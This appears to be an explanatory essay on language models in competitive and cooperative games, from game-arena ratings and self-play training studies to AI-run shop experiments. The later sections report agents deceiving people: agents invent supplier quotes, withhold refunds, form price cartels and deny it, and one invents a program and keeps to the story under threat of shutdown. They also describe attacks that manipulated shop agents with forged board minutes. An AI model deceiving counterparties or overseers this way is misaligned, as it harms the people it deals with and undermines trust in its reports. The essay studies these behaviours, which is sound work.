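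The other two are team games. In Word Association, which resembles the board game Codenames, one teammate gives a one-word clue and the other guesses which words on the board it refers to. In the Coin Game, two teammates move around a grid collecting coins, and each has a preferred colour. They cannot talk, so they have to coordinate by watching each other's moves.

Plomecka and colleagues combine the results into one Elo rating per model, using the chess scale, on which a player rated 400 points higher has ten-to-one odds of winning. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 424 points, 63 ahead of the next model, which would give it a 59 percent chance of beating that model in an average game. Both are Google's own models. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest rating in six of the nine games it played, including chess, bargaining and Word Association, and came second in two more. The same model was therefore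 best at both giving hints to a partner and beating an opponent at chess, as one would expect if general ability is enough for both.

The one exception was Gemini 4 Carbon. It came last of 39 models in Dots and Boxes, a children's pencil game in which players complete squares, although it produced more text per turn than any other model. It has no poker rating.

Plomecka and colleagues asked 15 researchers to rate each game's demands on six dimensions: planning, tactics, spatial reasoning, reasoning about uncertainty, social reasoning, and language. A model's score on a dimension is an average of its results, weighted toward the games rated more demanding on that dimension. Gemini 4 Carbon is at the upper end of all six. A model that wins nearly everywhere will score well on any weighted average of its results, so these scores are not six separate pieces of evidence. The social dimension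 also combines bluffing, deception and cooperation, so it cannot show whether a model is better at one than at another.

Comparing Claude Opus 5 with GPT-5.6 Sol is more informative, because they had almost the same overall ratings in the first release (247 and 243) but quite different strengths.

| Game | Wins for Claude Opus 5 | Draws | Wins for GPT-5.6 Sol | Which model reasoned at greater length |
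|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers, Four in a Row, Dots and Boxes, Lines of Action | 54 | 1 | 13 | Opus 5, by 1.7 to 2.9 times |
| Chess | 0 | 0 | 8 | About equal |
| Hex with hidden stones | 25 | 0 | 15 | Opus 5, by 3 times |
| Coin Game | 7 | 26 | 7 | Opus 5, by 3 times |
| Poker | 82 | 0 | 118 | Sol, by 2.2 times |
| Bargaining | 2 | 12 | 8 | Sol, by 2.1 times |

One model mostly did better at board games and the other at games with hidden information, with chess and Hex as exceptions. These results count against a single ability that determines performance in every game. They also don't show that one model is the better partner and the other the better opponent, because each model won one of two zero-sum games, checkers and poker, and they tied in the only cooperative game in the table.

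The last column suggests that the split is partly one of disposition, since each model tended to win where it wrote out more reasoning before it moved. Opus 5 may be able to play better poker if it is made to reason for longer. Longer reasoning did not always help, though, as Opus 5 reasoned three times as long in the Coin Game and gained nothing from it. In poker, Opus 5 also bet or raised in 49.6 percent of its actions, compared with 29.4 percent for Sol. Opus 5 may have bet too much, since an equilibrium player bluffs only as often as the odds allow, but these percentages do not show which bets were bluffs.

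The overall rating cannot show whether one ability underlies all these results, because it assumes that each model has a single strength. As Plomecka and colleagues acknowledge among their limitations, it would put the models in a single order even if their results in different games were unrelated. The separate ratings for each game are a better guide. For the 26 models rated in both Word Association and poker, the rank correlation between the two games is 0.43. The correlations for two more games, calculated the same way for the same 26 models, weaken the case for reading that figure as a sign that cooperating and competing are rather different skills.

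| | Poker | Chess | Coin Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word Association | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Coin Game | 0.18 | 0.66 | |
| Chess | 0.34 | | |

The two team games correlate at 0.70, but each also correlates strongly with chess, a purely adversarial game. Poker is the exception, correlating less strongly with chess than with Word Association. If cooperative and adversarial competence were separate, chess should have correlated with poker and not with the team games.

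Restriction of range may again partly explain poker's low correlations. Most of the 26 models have poker ratings between about 290 and 380, with margins of error of roughly 13 points either way, so their order within that band is uncertain. Two Google models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, also lower poker's correlation with Word Association. They rank in the top ten at Word Association but take the last two places at poker. Without them, the correlation rises from 0.43 to 0.59.

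The team games are an easy test of cooperation, however, because both teammates are copies of the same model. In Word Association, the player giving the clue only needs to know how it would interpret the clue itself. In Carroll and colleagues' kitchen game, programs trained through self-play also worked very well with their own copies but got in the way of people. A model might get the top score in Word Association and still give clues that confuse an unfamiliar partner. Both team games also end in a contest with another team, so neither is purely cooperative.

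Even a perfect correlation would not explain why the same models do well at both. Companies tend to improve many things at once, and a newer model may have had more practice at games of every kind. To find out whether one ability produces the other, researchers would need to train a model on one kind of game and test it on the other.

### Winning without understanding the opponent

All these rankings count wins or goals reached, but a program can beat an opponent without understanding it. Pluribus, for example, beat poker professionals without adjusting to any of them. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) examined whether language models that do well against an adaptive opponent can also infer what it is thinking.

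The experimenters used a game of hide-and-seek with two hiding places. In each of 50 rounds, both players chose a place simultaneously. The seeker gained a point if the choices matched and lost one if they didn't, and the hider's scores were the reverse. The opponents were simple programs whose workings the experimenters knew exactly. Some followed a fixed habit, such as repeating a choice that had just won. Others modelled the player. The simplest of these estimated how often the player picked each place, the next modelled the player as making such an estimate about *it*, and so on. These programs revised their predictions after every round, so they were fully responding opponents.

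Because the programs' expectations are recorded, Xie and colleagues could separate three things that a win count mixes together: the score itself, how accurately the model predicts the opponent's next choice, and how accurately it reports what the opponent expects *the model* to do.

A player who chooses by coin toss averages zero in this game, whatever the opponent does, so a large negative score means that the opponent found a pattern and exploited it. Against a program that models another learner, the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 lost 4.9 points per match as seeker and 11.1 as hider. The 72-billion-parameter version did worse, losing 13.0 and 16.1. A loss of 16 points means winning about 17 of 50 rounds. More general ability did not bring more adversarial competence here, at least within this one older family of models. Telling other models to reason for longer did not reliably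 help either.

Before training, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 lost 13.5 points per match as seeker and 14.4 as hider. After training on examples of good choices from past matches, it gained 2.3 points as seeker and lost only 1.2 as hider. Random choices would earn about the same, so the model may only have become harder to predict. Xie and colleagues checked the model's understanding after a closely related version of the training, which also raised its scores. Its predictions of the opponent's choices were better than before but still less accurate than a constant guess of 50 percent, and so were its reports of the opponent's expectations.

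The gains also depended on the opponent. One model that had learned by trial and error scored more than 33 points per match in either role against the program that repeats winning choices. It earned a point or less against the program that models another learner, and against GPT-5.4, another language model, it lost 8.6 points as seeker and 17.5 as hider. The model was competent, but only narrowly, as the second answer predicts.

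When Xie and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the rules by which the opponent updates its expectations, its predictions were within 0.001 of the true probability at 96.3 percent of the decision points. It could evidently handle reasoning of the form "she thinks that I think". In a separate test, they gave it the opponent's current expectations directly, and the share of decisions on which it picked the best available choice rose from 66.7 to 96.3 percent. But when it had only the record of past rounds, its reports of what the opponent expected were less accurate than a constant guess, and asking it to spell out those expectations did not reliably improve its predictions.

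These tests were small (54 decisions in six matches for the supplied expectations), and the game gives a model few clues about its opponent. An opponent who talks, hesitates or makes telling mistakes would reveal more. Still, GPT-5.4 can reason about an opponent's mind when given a description of it, but is poor at working out that description from the opponent's behaviour. The attacker that beat KataGo had an advantage similar to GPT-5.4's in the easier test, because it could consult KataGo's own network.

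Soares's laboratory AI also worked from a finished description that recorded its operators' habits as numbers on a graph. If an operator became suspicious, nobody would give it updated numbers.

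## Language models trained on competitive and cooperative games

The correlations between games in Game Arena may exist only because companies keep improving many skills at once. Researchers can avoid this problem by training several copies of one model, each on a different kind of game, and testing every copy on every kind. The copies start out identical, so if the one trained only on cooperative games does clearly better against opponents than the untrained model, something in its training must have caused the improvement.

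If practising game B raises a model's score at B by *y*, and practising game A instead raises it by *x*, then *x*/*y* is the share of the improvement that carries over from A. Any two games have different rules, so this share will usually be below one even when the skills are closely related. To judge how well cooperative practice carries over to a competitive game, it helps to compare its effect with that of practising another competitive game.

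### Three small games and a way of sharing out credit

In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters, on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn's three-card poker and a simplified version of the cooperative card game Hanabi. They trained one copy on each game and a fourth on all three. In Hanabi, the players see each other's cards but not their own. On each turn, a player gives a hint about the other's cards, discards a card or plays one. Both players score a point for every card either of them lays in the right order, up to four points in this version, and they lose all their points after three mistakes.

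The method is self-play with reinforcement learning, which makes choices that led to high rewards more likely. The difficulty is deciding which choices deserve the credit. The simplest version gives every move in a game the same credit, based on the final result. Yuan and colleagues instead add up the rewards from each turn to the end of the game and subtract the average of such sums for players in the same role:

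*A*<sub>k</sub> = (*r*<sub>k</sub> + *r*<sub>k+1</sub> + … + *r*<sub>K</sub>) − average for that role

Suppose a Hanabi player has three turns and receives rewards of 0, 1 and 0. Adding up the rewards from each turn to the end gives 1, 1 and 0. If the average is 0.6, subtracting it gives the turns credits of 0.4, 0.4 and −0.6. The first move, perhaps a useful hint, shares the credit for the point scored on the second turn. The last move gets no credit for that point because the card had already been played.

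Separate averages for each role matter in tic-tac-toe because the first player has an advantage. A draw is therefore a disappointing result for the first player and a good one for the second, but a shared average would treat the two alike. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also kept a separate average for each role, but gave the same credit to every turn.

Yuan and colleagues tested the trained copies on all three games and on a harder game related to each: Connect Four, Leduc poker (six cards and two rounds of betting) and a larger Hanabi worth up to six points. The copies played the board games against search programs of two strengths, and the poker games against programs using an equilibrium strategy or a close approximation to one. In Hanabi, each copy played with itself.

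### What carried over, and in which direction

The copy trained only on Hanabi matters most here because it resembles an AI system that has only practised working with others. The table shows average results per game, combining both seats for the competitive games. In the board games, a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, while poker results are winnings in chips.

| Test | Untrained | Trained on tic-tac-toe | Trained on Kuhn poker | Trained on Hanabi | Trained on all three |
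|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe, weaker opponent | −0.11 | 0.07 | −0.05 | −0.10 | 0.06 |
| Tic-tac-toe, stronger opponent | −0.53 | −0.33 | −0.46 | −0.53 | −0.38 |
| Connect Four, weaker opponent | −0.69 | −0.55 | −0.60 | −0.68 | −0.60 |
| Kuhn poker | −0.14 | −0.13 | −0.11 | −0.13 | −0.13 |
| Leduc poker | −0.66 | −0.61 | −0.39 | −0.57 | −0.49 |
| Small Hanabi (maximum 4) | 1.20 | 2.02 | 1.80 | 2.22 | 2.17 |
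| Larger Hanabi (maximum 6) | 0.83 | 1.79 | 1.76 | 2.04 | 2.21 |

Training on Hanabi nearly doubled the score at Hanabi but did almost nothing for tic-tac-toe or Connect Four. Training on tic-tac-toe improved tic-tac-toe results by about 0.2 per game against either opponent, while training on Hanabi improved them by no more than about 0.01. With 1,000 games in each seat, the standard error of such a difference is at most about 0.03. Kuhn poker, a competitive game, looks no more like tic-tac-toe than Hanabi does, yet training on it improved tic-tac-toe results by about a third as much as training on tic-tac-toe did. At face value, this favours the view that learning to compete requires experience of competition.

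The Kuhn poker results don't help decide the question, because none of the copies improved by more than luck could explain. Against an equilibrium player, the best possible average over both seats is zero, and every copy lost an average of at least 0.1 chips per hand. In Leduc poker, the copy trained on Hanabi did worse than the untrained model when it bet first and better when it bet second. A player can lose up to 13 chips in a hand of Leduc, so the copy's small overall gain may also be luck.

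Transfer in the opposite direction, from competitive to cooperative games, was large. Training on tic-tac-toe produced 80 percent as much improvement at small Hanabi as training on Hanabi itself, and training on Kuhn poker produced 59 percent as much. Tic-tac-toe has no hints, hidden cards or partner, so it seems unlikely to have taught much about cooperation.

Learning to write shorter, correctly formatted replies probably accounts for some of this. A reply in the wrong format ends a Hanabi game with no points, and some games also ended because the model wrote too much. All the training penalised long or badly formatted replies. When Yuan and colleagues retrained on tic-tac-toe without the length penalty, the share of small Hanabi games lost to overlong replies rose from 9.6 to 20.4 percent, and the score fell from about 50 to 38 percent of the maximum. If the lost games scored nothing,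 the additional losses explain a little under half of that fall. Some of a model's improvement at Hanabi may therefore have come from keeping its replies short enough, which would make the gap between the two directions look larger than it is.

Yuan and colleagues also trained an agent on both competitive games, tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker, and its results are hard to fit with either answer. It scored 24 percent of the maximum at small Hanabi, below the untrained model's 30 percent, although training on either game alone had raised the score to 45 percent or more. At Leduc poker it reached 30 on a scale where 100 is optimal play, compared with 63 for the copy trained on Kuhn poker alone. Adding tic-tac-toe is unlikely to have weakened its poker that much. It seems more likely that results vary a good deal from one training run to the next, in which case the lack of transfer from Hanabi to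 board games could be partly due to chance in a single run.

The competitive tests also lack an opponent that responds to the agent's habits. A search program looks for good moves in the current position, and an equilibrium player never changes its strategy. If cooperative practice teaches an agent to read other minds, these tests gave it little opportunity to use that skill.

Whether opponents adapted during training seemed to matter. When Yuan and colleagues trained a copy on tic-tac-toe against one fixed search program, it beat that program more often than the self-play copy did (an average of 0.30 compared with 0.07), but it was worse at Connect Four than even the untrained model. A copy trained on Kuhn poker against a fixed equilibrium player lost every game of tic-tac-toe and scored zero at Hanabi. That copy had probably stopped giving valid replies outside poker, since even a careless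 player sometimes draws at tic-tac-toe.

### Answering exam questions in groups

Yuan and colleagues put more weight on a different test, in which several agents answer questions in mathematics, science and other subjects together. They used two existing frameworks, treating one as competitive and the other as cooperative. In the competitive one, a debate framework, one agent argues for an answer, another looks for an alternative, and a judge decides. In the cooperative one, AutoGen, an assistant works on the question with a second agent that stands in for the user. They report scores averaged over seven sets of questions.

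| Training | Debate | AutoGen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.45 | 79.14 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 75.01 | 80.15 |
| Kuhn poker | 74.54 | 81.54 |
| Tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker | 75.24 | 80.34 |
| Hanabi | 73.70 | 81.54 |
| All three games | 75.96 | 82.15 |
| All three games, with SPIRAL's way of assigning credit | 74.23 | 80.39 |

The agent trained on all three games and the one trained only on the two competitive games did about equally well in debate, but in AutoGen the competitive-only agent scored 1.81 points lower. Yuan and colleagues conclude that cooperative games are necessary for skills to carry over to cooperative tasks, and are not merely "more data".

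Their own results give several reasons for doubt. The copy trained only on Kuhn poker had no cooperative practice either, yet it scored 81.54 in AutoGen, the same as the copy trained on Hanabi. The agent trained on all three games also had more playthroughs to learn from, because each game added 128 to every training step. Nearly three quarters of the gap comes from just three questions, two from the AIME (a set of 30 from an American mathematics competition) and one from a similar set of 40.

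The agent in the last row trained on Hanabi but did no better in AutoGen than the competitive-only agent. This result is at most weak evidence against cooperative practice, because the agent had not learned Hanabi well and scored only 25 percent on the small version. For the same reason, the comparison cannot show that including a cooperative game is enough.

In debate, the copy trained on Hanabi gained 1.25 points over the untrained model, about half as much as the copy trained on tic-tac-toe. The dispute is about this kind of transfer, from cooperative training to a supposedly competitive test. But the debate score is the share of questions the group answers correctly, not the share of debates one side wins, so it falls if the second agent persuades the judge to accept a wrong answer. No agent conceals anything to protect its own goal, and the "opponents" argue to help the group. A good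 score therefore shows that an agent is useful to the group in an argument, which most teams would consider cooperation.

Yuan and colleagues also looked at how groups failed on one set of graduate-level science questions in the debate framework. Training on all three games reduced failures of interaction, such as ignoring another agent's input or drifting off the task, by 11.5 percent, and reduced formatting errors and repetitive loops by about 7 percent. Yuan and colleagues quote reasoning that suggests how this happened. In Hanabi, an agent considers whether a hint means that its partner wants it to play a card. In AutoGen, an agent notices that the assistant has left out the word that normally ends the conversation, and guesses that the assistant is unsure of its answer. The two passages look alike, and inferring doubt from an omission is the kind of theory of mind that an agent facing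 a suspicious opponent would need. But these are selected examples, and the untrained model may produce similar ones.

Yuan and colleagues repeated the training on all three games with an 8-billion-parameter model and found similar gains, 2.60 points in debate and 3.90 in AutoGen. They did not report results for models of that size trained on only one kind of game. Both models are very small by 2026 standards, so these experiments cannot show whether a model with much more general ability would apply more of what it learned in Hanabi to competitive games.

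### From zero-sum games to mathematics

In *SPIRAL*, Liu and colleagues tested whether learning to beat opponents improves a model's performance on tasks without an opponent. They trained models by self-play on three zero-sum games (tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game), then tested them on eight sets of mathematics and general reasoning questions. The training included no such questions. The average score of Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 34.0 to 44.5. Training on Kuhn poker alone, which uses three cards, raised the score to 43.4 and so produced about nine tenths of the improvement. Another copy, trained to imitate 25,000 winning games by a larger model instead of training by self-play, reached 39.7.

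To study what carried over from games to mathematics, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 classify the reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, the model worked through cases one by one in 72 percent of games and 71 percent of solutions. It calculated expected values in 78 percent of games but only 28 percent of solutions. A player who holds the jack and faces a bet can list what folding and calling would cost, much as a student can split an equation into cases. This fits the idea of a common core well, but the skill that carried over was methodical casework, which is not specific to competition.

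The gain also depended heavily on the model's earlier training. Qwen3-4B-Base is a base model, trained to continue text but not yet to follow instructions. Three base models gained between 8.0 and 10.5 points. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which already followed instructions, gained 2.0, and a model that had already learned to reason at length gained 1.4. Much of what the games taught the base models may therefore have been to think a problem through and give an answer, which ordinary training would have taught them anyway. Liu and colleagues' partial reply is that practice against a random player did not help, and practice against a fixed language model helped less than self-play. A model therefore needs a worthwhile opponent to learn from these games, though it may still be learning what ordinary training would teach.

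Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, tried to reproduce the result by running SPIRAL's published code on the same base model. On one set of competition problems, the model scored 50 percent before training and 45 percent after, whereas Liu and colleagues had reported a rise from 42.4 to 61.6. The drop amounts to two questions out of 40, and Feng and colleagues were promoting a rival method. They describe a training run of about 30 GPU-hours (hours of work by one processor), compared with about 200 for Liu and colleagues. If they trained SPIRAL for as short a time as their own method, the model may have had too little practice.

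Feng and colleagues argue that a model rewarded only for winning may learn rules that are useless elsewhere, such as "King beats Queen". Their method has GPT-4 grade the model's reasoning during play and gives more weight to games in which the model reasoned in general terms. The model's scores on competition mathematics rose, but the improvement can't be credited to competitive play alone, because GPT-4 is a much stronger model and its grades shaped the training.

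*GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful comparison because it also tested training material that was not games. Qwen3-4B-Base was trained to imitate the larger Qwen3-32B on different material, with the same amount of text each time. Before this training, the model averaged 45.5 on 13 sets of reasoning questions. It averaged 60.6 after imitating play in SPIRAL's three games, and 60.8 after imitating solutions to reasoning problems that were not games. A larger collection of automatically written zero-sum games raised the average to 62.5, and self-play on those games then added 2.4 points. Opponents were therefore hardly essential, since material without them gave about nine tenths of the largest gain from imitation.

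Self-play may also bring out abilities that a model already has. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) examined a related method, in which a model sets problems for itself and solves them. The trained model did better than the untrained one when each had only a few attempts at a question. With many attempts, the untrained model did better, but that difference was not statistically significant. These results may mean that training mostly makes a model more reliable at giving good answers it could already find. If the same holds for competitive games, a model that starts to win after a little practice may have had most of the necessary ability beforehand.

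### Which game taught what

Liu and colleagues say that each of their games teaches a different skill: spatial reasoning for tic-tac-toe, reasoning about probability for Kuhn poker, and strategy for negotiation. Their evidence comes from matches between models trained on one game each, in games none of them had practised, rather than from a comparison of all three games on mathematics. The tic-tac-toe model won 56.0 percent of its games of Snake, and the poker model won 91.7 percent at Pig Dice, where players decide when to stop rolling. The negotiation model won 55.8 percent at Truth and Deception, a game about misleading the other player.

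These specialities almost disappear against Gemini 2.0 Flash, a language model from outside the experiment. The table shows the percentage of games won.

| Model | Snake | Pig Dice | Truth and Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 7.8 | 0.2 | 49.6 |
| Version that follows instructions, with no SPIRAL training | 25.2 | 97.6 | 75.5 |
| Trained on tic-tac-toe | 28.1 | 97.6 | 79.9 |
| Trained on Kuhn poker | 27.7 | 98.8 | 81.6 |
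| Trained on negotiation | 26.4 | 98.6 | 82.8 |
| Trained on all three | 31.6 | 99.8 | 84.0 |

The last column comes closest to testing whether a model needs practice at deception to be good at it. Kuhn poker rewards bluffing, and each player in the negotiation game has information that the other lacks, while tic-tac-toe has no hidden information. Yet the model trained on tic-tac-toe won 79.9 percent of its games of Truth and Deception, within three points of the model trained on negotiation. The instruction-following version, which was not trained on any of the three games, won 75.5 percent. Practice at concealment seems to have added very little to general competence, which is some evidence for the first answer, though tic-tac-toe is itself competitive.

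Gemini 2.0 Flash did not learn from its defeats, so a model could keep beating it with the same trick. These wins also do not show that competing with deceivers gives a model a deeper understanding of other minds. Xie and colleagues' hide-and-seek model also scored better after training, but it did not learn to predict its opponent well.

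## A shop run by a language model

Gemini 2.0 Flash would keep falling for the same trick, but a customer who asks politely for a discount and is refused may come back with a forged document. In 2025, Anthropic had one of its Claude models run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The customers wanted snacks, and many also wanted to see what they could get away with. The model therefore needed both cooperative and adversarial competence, often for the same sale.

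### The first month

Anthropic's *Project Vend* covers about a month of trading. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for paying. The shopkeeper, nicknamed Claudius, was Claude Sonnet 3.7, told to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, email wholesalers, keep notes, set prices and talk to customers on the messaging service Slack. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, stocked the shop and, without telling Claudius, played the part of the wholesalers.

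Claudius was a decent buyer. When someone asked for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers, and it took up a customer's idea of selling unusual goods by advance order. It was much worse at managing money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, which sell for $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. After one employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted them, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. Customers talked it into offering discount codes, lowering prices it had already quoted, and sometimes giving things away, including a tungsten cube. One customer questioned a 25 percent discount for Anthropic employees when 99 percent of the customers were Anthropic employees. Claudius agreed and announced the end of discount codes, but was offering them again within days.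 The shop lost money, most steeply after Claudius made a large purchase of metal cubes.

Claudius may have lacked the ability to cope with people working against it, or its training may have disposed it to please them, so that it hardly tried to resist. Anthropic leans towards disposition, speculating that training as a helpful assistant made the model far too willing to grant requests.

In support of that view, Claudius refused when the same customers asked for sensitive items and for instructions on making harmful substances, so it could evidently resist persistent people when it had a reason to. But developers train models at length to refuse dangerous requests, including disguised ones, so Claudius had practice at this kind of resistance as well as a motive. Some of its failures were simply bad shopkeeping, which neither explanation covers. When it passed up the Irn-Bru offer, nobody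 was working against it, and accepting would have pleased the customer and made about $85.

Better evidence comes from other shops that Andon Labs ran. By August 2025 it had seven machines in all and more than 500 users, and people usually tried to trick each deployment several times a day. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes an agent using Claude Sonnet 4 that held a happy hour at which everything cost $1, and agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck at that price. It also sold a customer $50,000 of shop credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. When someone asked whether the happy hour was financially viable, the agent estimated that it had promised goods costing about $493,345 for $40 of revenue. It wrote to Andon Labs for guidance, then cancelled the orders. It needed no instruction in arithmetic or fraud to do this.

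Andon Labs found that reminding agents of their profit goal helped them resist exploitative requests, which suggests they were already able to. Yet the agents also gave discounts after being explicitly told not to, so an instruction given in advance helped less than a reminder at the time. The agents' tendency to please could have outweighed the instruction, or they could have lost track of it by then.

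The agents could also deceive people. One using GPT-5 invented a program that it claimed to use to fill Amazon shopping carts. When an Andon Labs employee questioned it, the agent gave the program a name and a list of inputs, and it kept to its story when threatened with shutdown, though the employee did not believe any of it. According to Andon Labs, practically all such inventions were attempts to please a customer, so these agents used deception to be helpful.

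Some successful tricks reveal little about the model. At first, the agents could see only a user's name in Slack, so some customers copied an Andon Labs employee's profile and persuaded an agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each. A person still had to approve purchases, and no order went through. The agent could not have told the fake account from the real one, though the price might have been a clue that something was wrong.

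### A better shopkeeper, still easy to fool

A follow-up with the same title, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), came out in December. Claudius now used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. It had tools to track customers and orders, compare suppliers on the web, and see what it had paid for each item, and it could take payment before ordering. A second agent made custom merchandise and even earned a profit on some of the tungsten cubes after Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

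Anthropic reports that Claudius became much better at good-faith business but that its eagerness to please still left it vulnerable to adversarial testers. During a vote on a name for a new supervising agent, one employee claimed that their whole part of the organisation had voted for "Big Dawg", a name suggested by a colleague called Mihir. Claudius accepted this without evidence. After someone proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", Claudius announced that Mihir was now chief executive, and the experimenters had to step in. Claudius and its supervisor were also ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until someone told them that a 1958 law forbids it, though most human shopkeepers probably wouldn't have known about the law either.

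Anthropic changed the model, the instructions and the tools together, so it is hard to tell which change produced the improvement. Anthropic thinks one of the most effective changes was a procedure that made Claudius check prices and delivery times before answering a request. This would help with honest and dishonest customers alike, since it doesn't require Claudius to suspect anyone. Customers had also grown tired of pressing for discounts and moved on to other tricks, so discounts fell partly because customers tried less often to get them. Anthropic had not trained the model as a shopkeeper or added new defences against manipulation, so the gains did not come from adversarial training designed for the shop.

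The supervising agent, named Seymour Cash, was supposed to provide the toughness that Claudius lacked. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80 percent and giveaways by half. Cash refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to go easy on customers, but approved about eight times as many. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop the whole price of an item instead of part of it. Anthropic suspects that the business started to make money in spite of Cash, its chief executive, and notes that Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both were the same underlying model.

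### Seventy journalists and a forged board meeting

In November 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs installed the shop in the newsroom of the *Wall Street Journal* and invited the paper's reporters to attack it. The journalist Joanna Stern (2025) described the next three weeks in *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine*, which To Vima republished.

The first version again used Sonnet 3.7, and with only a few people in the Slack channel it followed the rules. Then Stern let in nearly 70 colleagues. One of them, Katherine Long, exchanged more than 140 messages with Claudius to persuade it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it then declared a day of free goods. Another made up a company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, accused Claudius of breaking it, and demanded that it stop charging for goods. Claudius cut every price to zero. Around the same time, it bought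 a PlayStation 5, a live fish and some wine, and gave them all away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red.

After a week, the journalists got the second version, with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash. For a while it rejected price cuts and special requests. Long then came back with a document that supposedly proved the shop was a public-benefit corporation with a mission to bring joy to the newsroom, along with minutes of a board meeting that had never happened. In the minutes, the board suspended Cash's authority to approve decisions and stopped all profit-making sales. Claudius passed this on to Cash, and after the two discussed it, Cash gave in and everything was free again.

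The second collapse is harder than the first to blame on eagerness to please. The agents had been refusing favours, so they were apparently trying to resist. When Long's old method stopped working, she switched to forged board minutes, and the agents didn't adapt by checking whether the board existed. But the minutes contained an order, not a request for a favour, and models learn in training to obey whoever seems to be in charge. The agents may have been disposed to comply with anything that looked official.

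Anthropic and Andon Labs offered Stern another explanation, that Claudius's context window (the amount of text a model can take into account at once) may have filled up. A model loses track of its goals more easily as it has more conversation to process. The quieter first days fit this explanation, as does what Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs later told Fortune (2026), that the shop's agent is very good when it has a single task but gets overwhelmed "as soon as you ask a hundred things in parallel". Dealing with seventy journalists would therefore have been hard for Claudius even if none of them had tried to trick it.

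### A simulated year of selling drinks

Andon Labs also built a simulated version of the shop. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current edition, in which an agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year and its score is averaged over five runs. The agent must haggle with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. According to the Japanese site TechFeed, each agent starts with $500 and exchanges 3,000 to 6,000 messages in a run. Its instructions are to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance.

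Under those instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 behaved very differently from Claudius. Inc. magazine reports that Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,017, compared with $5,478 for the previous leader, Gemini 3 Pro. According to the website Claude World, it got a 40 percent price cut from one supplier by promising loyalty, although it was also buying from competitors and placed only one more order with that supplier. It invented lower quotes from other suppliers, and in its review of the year it listed not paying refunds as a successful strategy.

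In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. Opus 4.6 organised its three rivals into a price cartel. Futurism reports that it also steered competitors towards expensive suppliers and, several simulated months later, denied having done so.

Simulated suppliers and customers may be easier to exploit than real ones. A real wholesaler who had given 40 percent off for loyalty would probably ask questions when the orders stopped, and a real customer who never got a refund could complain to the whole office. Many of the models noticed that they were in a simulation. Some used this to excuse what they did, so their conduct may be a poor guide to how they would treat real people.

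The table lists the Claude models in order of release. Its later rows draw on Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

| Model | Conduct | Result alone | Result in the Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | Declined to collude, on ethical grounds | | |
| Opus 4.6 | Lied to suppliers, withheld refunds, organised a cartel | $8,017 | |
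| Opus 4.7 | Much like Opus 4.6 | Better than Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | Lost to GPT-5.5, beat Opus 4.8 |
| Opus 4.8 | Fixed prices less often, with no other deception found | Far below Opus 4.7 | Lost to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, beat Fable 5 |
| Fable 5 | Lied to a supplier, proposed cartels | Well below Opus 4.7 | Lost to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 |
| Opus 5 (July 2026) | Invented supplier bids, broke agreements with rivals | $11,182 | About $7,000, second to GPT-5.6 Sol |

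The instruction to maximise profit does not explain this sequence by itself. Claudius was also told to make a profit, and Sonnet 4.5 kept to what it called an honest strategy in Andon Labs' tests. The later models had changed, at least in how they treat simulated strangers, which makes it less likely that training a language model as an assistant always makes it a pushover.

### Schemers that lose

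The Arena is the harder test, because rival agents respond to what an agent does. In the round of July 2026, all three agents bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. TechCrunch, quoted by the blogger Reece (2026), reported that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 and, when the others agreed, cut its own price to $2.14. Customers in the Arena almost always choose the cheapest option. For example, if they buy 300 bottles, three sellers who keep the agreement earn $65 each, while a seller who undercuts the others by a cent can earn up to $192. The gain lasts only until the others cut their prices too. Sol finished first with about $7,400. Opus 5 made over a third less in the Arena than it did alone, although some of that drop must come from sharing customers rather than from being outwitted.

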